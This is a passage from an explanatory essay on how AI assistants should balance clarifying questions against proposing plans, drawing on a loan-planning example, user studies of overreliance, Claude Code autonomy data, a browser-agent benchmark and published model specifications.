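The cost profiles suggest that this problem is smaller than it looks. Time-poor and money-tight applicants should find the choice easy, because one plan costs them 2 and the other 9. Only risk-averse applicants face a close decision, with costs of 3 and 4, and choosing wrong costs them just 1 point more. For each type of applicant, extra shifts cost about as much as a weekend job, so choosing between those two is hard for everyone and hardly anyone gains from it. A set of plans with a low expected minimum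 cost will often be easy to choose from too, if people recognise which plan suits them.

### Two plans or four

Two to four plans are far fewer than most overload experiments used. In the comparisons that Scheibehenne and colleagues collected, the smaller set averaged seven options and the larger averaged 34, and the larger set always had at least ten. *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) describes a more recent experiment in which satisfaction was highest with 12 options. Results differ even near the low end. People who chose from ten products were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than people who chose from three, but it made almost no difference whether people chose from 12 red wines or three.

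So a third plan probably won't make people give up, but it may take them more effort to choose. In the experiment with the peak at 12 options, people found the choice more mentally demanding as the set grew, even while their satisfaction was still rising. A plan also takes longer to read and judge than a wine label. If each plan involves three kinds of burden, going from two plans to four raises the number of things an applicant has to weigh from six to twelve, and the number of possible comparisons between plans from one to six.

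In the loan example, the second plan easily justifies this effort. It lowers the expected cost from 4.5, for spending cuts alone, to 2.2, so it is worth showing unless comparing the two plans takes more than 2.3 points of effort. A third plan needs a different justification, because the pair already includes the best plan for every profile. Suppose one applicant in twenty can neither work extra shifts nor spend less, and each of them would gain 6 points from having refinancing as an option. That gain averages 0.3 points across all applicants, so the assistant should show the third plan only if reading it takes less than 0.3 points of effort. Yadav and colleagues found that about three plans give most of the benefit, but their simulated users spent no effort reading, so for real people three is closer to an upper limit.

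Asking whether time is the tightest constraint has the same expected cost as showing both plans, 2.2, so the better choice is whichever is less work for the applicant. Answering a yes-or-no question is easier than reading two detailed plans, but reading two one-sentence plans may be easier than answering a question the applicant has never considered. The assistant can therefore show short summaries first and write out only the plan the applicant picks.

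### Less checking after questions

People who put effort into answering an assistant's questions may put less into checking its recommendations. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people and six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, having a smart lock installed, planning a night in New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Each participant dealt with three of these. Half the participants answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half received the recommendation immediately.

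Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a hard constraint with a preference that the participant had not yet stated. For the lock, one part required installation within a week and left open whether the participant would install it or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts. It then gave a recommendation of about 200 words, which the researchers had assembled from prepared paragraphs to control every error.

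Each participant received three recommendations. One was correct, and the other two each broke a single constraint. The flawed recommendations still matched what the participant had said. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves got one they could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout, so participants could find the error just by comparing the recommendation with them. Participants had instructions to check the recommendation against the requirements, but these did not mention errors.

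| | No questions | Two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error in flawed recommendations | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

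All these differences were statistically significant except the one for naming the error. Participants who had answered questions also felt the assistant understood them better, but they did not trust it more in general. They also reviewed correct recommendations faster (53 seconds against 76), so dealing with errors accounted for only part of the other group's extra time.

Among participants who had answered questions, 60% accepted a flawed recommendation when the error was in a part the questions had touched, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also named the error less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. In the group that answered no questions, 39% accepted a flawed recommendation, so the extra acceptance was mostly for errors in the parts people had just discussed.

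Participants who answered questions accepted more recommendations partly because the recommendations fit their preferences better. For the group that answered none, the researchers chose the preferences at random, so a participant who wanted professional installation might be told to fit the lock themselves and have good reason to ask for a change. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of recommendations to 11% when the assistant asked questions first. This accounts for part of the rise in acceptance of correct recommendations. Some participants who were asked no questions must also have rejected flawed recommendations because of their preferences, without noticing the error.

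Participants also did not become worse overall at telling good recommendations from bad. They accepted correct recommendations 22 percentage points more often than flawed ones without questions, and 24 points more often with questions. With questions, they were more willing to accept both kinds. The clearest sign that they became less careful is that they named errors less often in the parts they had discussed, because a recommendation that better matches someone's preferences does not make a problem with the delivery date harder to see.

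The experiment gives a rough idea of how much this could matter for the loan. Suppose one plan in ten breaks one of the applicant's stated limits, and following it is 7 points worse than following a corrected version. If questions make applicants 13 percentage points more likely to accept such a plan, the loss is 0.1 × 0.13 × 7, or about 0.09 points. If the flaw is always in a part that the assistant asked about, the increase is 21 percentage points and the loss is about 0.15 points. Both losses are small next to the 2.3 points gained by asking about time, but they are large enough to cancel out the benefit of a question that barely improves the plan. The loss would be much greater for a step that the applicant cannot undo. These rates may also be wrong for loans, because nobody in the experiment had to live with the recommendation, and people may check a plan more carefully when it will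 take up their next six months.

### Why people check less, and what could help

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first comes from research on conversation. When one person asks a question, the other answers, and the first shows that they took the answer in, both conclude that they understand each other and can move on. Someone who has told the assistant how they want the lock installed, and sees that choice in the recommendation, may therefore feel that installation is settled, even though they have settled only their preference and not the deadline. The second explanation is that a paragraph written around a person's own choice looks right to them, however the assistant learned of it. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because every part that the assistant asked about was also personalised. Participants may have read faster because they had already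 thought about the topic, but familiarity alone would not explain why they felt less need to double-check.

If feeling settled is the cause, good questions could make the problem worse, since they give people more reason to think the assistant has understood. An assistant also cannot count on careful users to make up for this. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI.

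One remedy takes no effort from the user. Before showing a plan, the assistant can recheck whether the parts it asked about meet the stated limits. If an applicant has said that they prefer Saturday shifts, the assistant should confirm that the first pay from those shifts would arrive before the lender's deadline, because the applicant may check the plan only for the word "Saturday".

The assistant can also list what it is still assuming. For the loan, it might write that it has planned around the applicant's free evenings, but does not know whether their employer has extra shifts to offer or whether their rent is about to go up. Zheng and colleagues warn against simply marking a topic as covered, which could strengthen the impression that it needs no more attention. The list should not defend the plan. In earlier research that Zheng and colleagues review, explanations made people more likely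 to accept both right and wrong advice, while links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. But sources would not have exposed the errors in this experiment, because the flawed paragraphs described the products accurately, and participants instead needed a reminder of their own requirements.

A third possibility is to ask a question after the plan instead of before it, such as "Which of these payment dates falls before your payday?" The person has to look at the plan again to answer this, but could answer "Does this look right?" without checking. In other studies, such prompts reduced overreliance on AI advice, but people liked them less. They also use up the attention that a limit on questions is meant to save. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested any of these remedies. Until someone does, the sensible time to ask such a question is just before a step the applicant cannot undo,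 such as signing for the new loan in a refinancing.

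## What current assistants do and what their developers ask of them

Assistants already in use ask questions, offer options and wait for corrections, and one developer has published figures on how often this happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines records from Claude Code, the company's assistant for programmers, which edits files and runs commands for the user. Claude Code can stop partway through a task to ask a question, and the user can interrupt it.

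In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns (stretches of work between user messages) on the most complex ones and went ahead without asking in the rest, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

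| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
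| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code stopped to offer a choice nearly three times as often as it stopped to clarify a vague request. In the loan example, offering a choice would mean showing plans A and B instead of asking whether time is tight. Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem implies that a well-chosen set of options is also a good question.

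The percentages do not show whether the options Claude offered differed in how much they would demand of the user. A choice between a quick patch and a week-long rewrite would show how much time the user has, while a choice between two equally easy patches would show almost nothing. Claude also classified its own reasons for stopping, and Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Some of the stops may come from the product's design. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* describes a plan mode, in which Claude Code behaves more like an ordinary chatbot, and a default requirement to get permission before running commands.

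Users rely more on corrections as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. This pattern fits users who have learned to let the assistant proceed and step in when something looks wrong, though they may just be attempting harder tasks.

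That works well for code partly because mistakes are easy to find. Anthropic notes that programmers can test software, compare versions and review the result before releasing it, whereas checking advice on law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. Half of all turns also last less than about 45 seconds, so a user can often object before much work depends on a wrong assumption. Gulati and colleagues found that supplying missing information helped most at that stage.

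The larger difference is who does the work. Claude Code carries out most of the steps itself, and a programmer who dislikes the result can discard it. A loan applicant has to carry out the plan themselves and may discover that it is too hard only after two months of spending cuts. The coding records show that people can supervise an assistant by correcting it when they see errors quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that someone following a six-month plan could do the same.

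### How browser agents ask, and whether it helps

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models on tasks closer to everyday life, such as ordering food, booking a place to stay or finding a gym. Using a web browser, the models researched answers for 38 information tasks and carried out 36 action tasks on copies of real websites. GPT-5.6-terra played the users, who included experts, older people, young people and people with a deadline. It received the original instructions but wrote each request as that user might phrase it, so a request could omit some details and add others. The tested models received only the request and could ask up to five questions.

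| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks | Total questions | Questions about something the user left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
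| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |

Users left out more on information tasks than on action tasks, yet seven of the nine models hardly ever asked about the information tasks. The models that asked the most questions were not the best at finding what users had left out. GPT-6 Astra asked more than twice as many questions as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but each asked roughly 25 times about something the user had left out.

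Of the 609 questions, 24% were about an omitted requirement, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were about things the task did not require. Some of the 53% were confirmations, so not all of them were wasted. On action tasks where the user wanted to review things first, the models asked questions in 78% of cases, mostly for confirmation. When the user told them to act, they asked in only 16% of cases.

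Even when the models asked about a requirement that had been omitted, they often failed to meet it. On information tasks, they met 10 of the 33 omitted requirements they asked about (30%), compared with 61% of the same requirements when they had the original instructions. On action tasks, they met 14 of the 20 they asked about. When Li and colleagues compared runs of the same task, four models did better in the runs where they asked a question and five did worse.

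In a more direct test of the effect of asking, GPT-6 Astra was run again and had to ask at least one question before acting. On the users' own requests, its average completion score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance, and it took about a third more steps. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because five tasks went from success to failure and one went from failure to success.

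In those five tasks, the simulated user's answer added a condition that was not in the instructions. Sometimes the condition was an error, such as a year that did not match the website's data, but one was a request to confirm by message before hiring someone. GPT-6 Astra followed these answers and submitted nothing, which counted as a failure because the scoring compared the outcome with the original instructions. Real people also usually add a condition when they explain what they would find hard, and a good adviser would change the plan to fit it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against asking people what they would find hard.

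The results show that getting information from the user is only part of the problem. Across the nine models, average completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the users' requests. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the model had used what the user said and still got something wrong. In 17.1%, the model lost points only over things the user had never mentioned, and a better question might have prevented these losses. That share was 22.9% for older users and 6.2% for experts.

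Users can also dislike being given options. One simulated user with a deadline asked for a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The model suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage, and met three of the four requirements. The user rated the response 2 out of 5 and objected to the list of options. Someone who asks for a simple dinner probably wants one suggestion, just as some loan applicants want to hear only one plan.

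### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI warns that an assistant might take "clean up my desktop" as an instruction to delete every file. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

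This is close to the value of information, which is zero when no answer to a question would change the plan the assistant recommends. But "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide how much a question must improve the plan to be worth the user's trouble.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists a more general rule that combines asking with proposing: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." This is a guideline-level rule, the kind that users can override most easily. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference, and explains that users can change guideline-level defaults without an explicit instruction. So an applicant who writes "I'm on my break, just pick one" has probably said enough for the assistant to stop asking questions.

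OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise later revisions. The August 2026 summary covers advice to teenagers, false premises, candour about a model's limits and some small changes, but it does not mention clarifying questions. Under a more relevant principle from September 2025, an assistant that acts for someone should have their explicit or implied agreement on the actions it may take, the subgoals it may pursue and the costs it may incur. OpenAI compares this to a consultant's contract with a client, so it probably had money and side effects in mind more than fatigue. The principle would still suit a personal plan, because an applicant could agree in advance to give up two evenings a week but not four.

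OpenAI has also built early correction into a product. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show a plan when it starts work, so the user can redirect it before it finishes. OpenAI says this helps users get what they need with less back and forth. The model still proposes first, but the user can correct it at the point where a correction wastes the least work. However, the plan covers how the model will do its work, so a user could approve its plan for researching loans without learning that it will recommend spending cuts.

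Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is *Claude's constitution*, which it wrote mainly for Claude to read. The Decoder quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them" and to give information that fits their specific situation. These aims conflict slightly, because Claude has to learn about someone's situation before it can fit advice to it, and a string of personal questions can make users feel they must justify themselves to get help. Anthropic is more definite about ambiguous tasks. In its study of Claude Code, it says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same.

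When OpenAI announced the February 2025 Model Spec, it similarly said that models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them. An assistant could respect the user's judgement in this way by asking about free evenings, by showing plans A and B, or by proposing B and making it easy to object, so the principle does not determine which of the four responses is best. It counts most heavily against recommending D without explanation, because the assistant would then be deciding for the applicant how to trade time against money.

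Neither company promises that its models already behave as described. OpenAI aims to write the Model Spec up to three months ahead of current behaviour, and it acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or teach models something that conflicts with it. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals. In PersonaCUABench, the two companies' models asked questions more often than the other seven models. But most of their questions were not about anything the user had left out, so they seem to have learned the habit of asking better than they have learned what to ask.

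### Forethought's proposal for important decisions

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft wording for documents like these. Under that wording, the assistant should often ask questions before advising, but should make a recommendation if the person wants one and has given enough context. The proposal is an exploratory note based on a few days' work, and its author calls the conclusions very tentative.

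The author wrote down the advice they hoped to see in four scenarios and compared it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The assistants often began a detailed analysis instead of recognising that they did not know enough. This is one person's judgement of a few conversations, but it is consistent with results from PersonaCUABench, where most models rarely asked questions on the information tasks.

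In one scenario, a restless product manager at a bank asks what else they could do. The suggested reply describes four directions, including starting a company and joining a small one, then asks what is behind the restlessness and offers possible answers, such as boredom or wanting more meaningful work. The person gets something useful even if they never reply, and the question is easier to answer after reading about the alternatives. But they have to read four descriptions, which may all be irrelevant, before they reach the question.

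In another scenario, an executive is about to meet several teams that all want more computing power. In the suggested reply, the assistant questions whether a meeting is the right way to decide and asks whether the executive can change it. The executive answers that a delay would be annoying and there is no time for a long process. The assistant accepts this and makes a recommendation. It learns how burdensome further questions would be by asking one and seeing how the executive reacts.

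Forethought's most distinctive suggestion is that the assistant look for options the person has not considered. People often present a decision as a choice between two options when there are others. The loan calculations cannot capture this because they start from a fixed list of plans. An applicant might ask whether to work extra shifts or cut spending when their best plan is to stay in their job and reapply in six months. The assistant would have to think of that plan itself, because questions about the applicant's time or money would not reveal it.

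The more consequential the decision, the more willing the assistant should be to question the person's framing of it. Forethought suggests that the assistant consider whether the person would thank it for doing so, now or in hindsight. This roughly weighs a question's value against its burden. It also allows for questions that are irritating at first but useful later, which a measure of immediate satisfaction would miss.

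Under the draft, the assistant would also raise important effects on other people, provided it says openly that this is separate from the user's own priorities. This will seldom matter for someone choosing between loan plans. When it does, an assistant with an opinion about the outcome has more reason to keep its estimate of the user's costs separate from its view of what the user should do.

### Remembering what people said before

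An assistant that remembers past conversations could avoid repeating some questions. If an applicant mentioned last spring that they had no free evenings, the assistant could begin with that constraint in mind. Whether this improves the plan depends on whether the information is still true and how well the assistant uses it.

Li and colleagues' study is relevant to the first condition. In another rerun, they gave GPT-6 Astra each user's profile, including details such as income, time pressure, frugality and tolerance for risk. A cost profile requires exactly this kind of information, and an assistant with a good memory might gather much the same information over time. Yet the average completion score fell by 0.027 on information tasks and rose by 0.028 on action tasks, though the rise could have been due to chance. Average satisfaction on information tasks did not change.

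The profile did affect how the model wrote. Experts received longer answers and were about a third of a point more satisfied on a five-point scale. Older users received shorter answers that met fewer of their requirements, and they were no more satisfied. The model seems to have used the profile partly to decide how much to say, which is little help to someone who needs a different plan. The scoring didn't count changing the task to suit the person as a benefit, though, so it may have missed some benefits.

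Those profiles were always up to date, but a real memory can become wrong when someone changes jobs or recovers from an illness. Suppose an applicant said that time was their tightest constraint, and that 2% of such people stop being short of time each month. The rest of the loan example stays the same. After one month, asking again is worth only 0.09 points, which may be less than the trouble of answering. After a year, about 22% are no longer short of time. Relying on the old answer is still much better than having no answer, but it leads to an expected cost of 3.1 points, and asking again lowers that to 2.1.

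A rule against repeated questions could block this check. The attention cost defined by Zhang and colleagues gives a question a low value if the user has already answered it. This makes sense within one conversation, but a year later the same question may be the most useful one to ask. How soon to ask again should depend on how quickly the answer is likely to change. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues found that people's general willingness to take risks was highly stable over six months. But a person's savings or working hours can change in a week.

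Outdated memories also differ in how easily users can correct them. If the assistant remembers free evenings that the applicant no longer has, it will recommend extra shifts, and the applicant will probably object. If it remembers that the applicant cannot work evenings when they now can, it will leave extra shifts out of its plan, and the applicant will have nothing to object to. A remembered limit therefore needs checking more than a remembered ability, especially when it rules out a plan that would otherwise be best.

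The assistant can do this in the sentence that introduces the plan: "I've left out extra shifts because you told me in March that you had no free evenings." An applicant whose evenings are still full can read on without answering. Putting the remark before the plan is safer than putting it after, since people may check a plan less carefully once it appears to reflect something they said.
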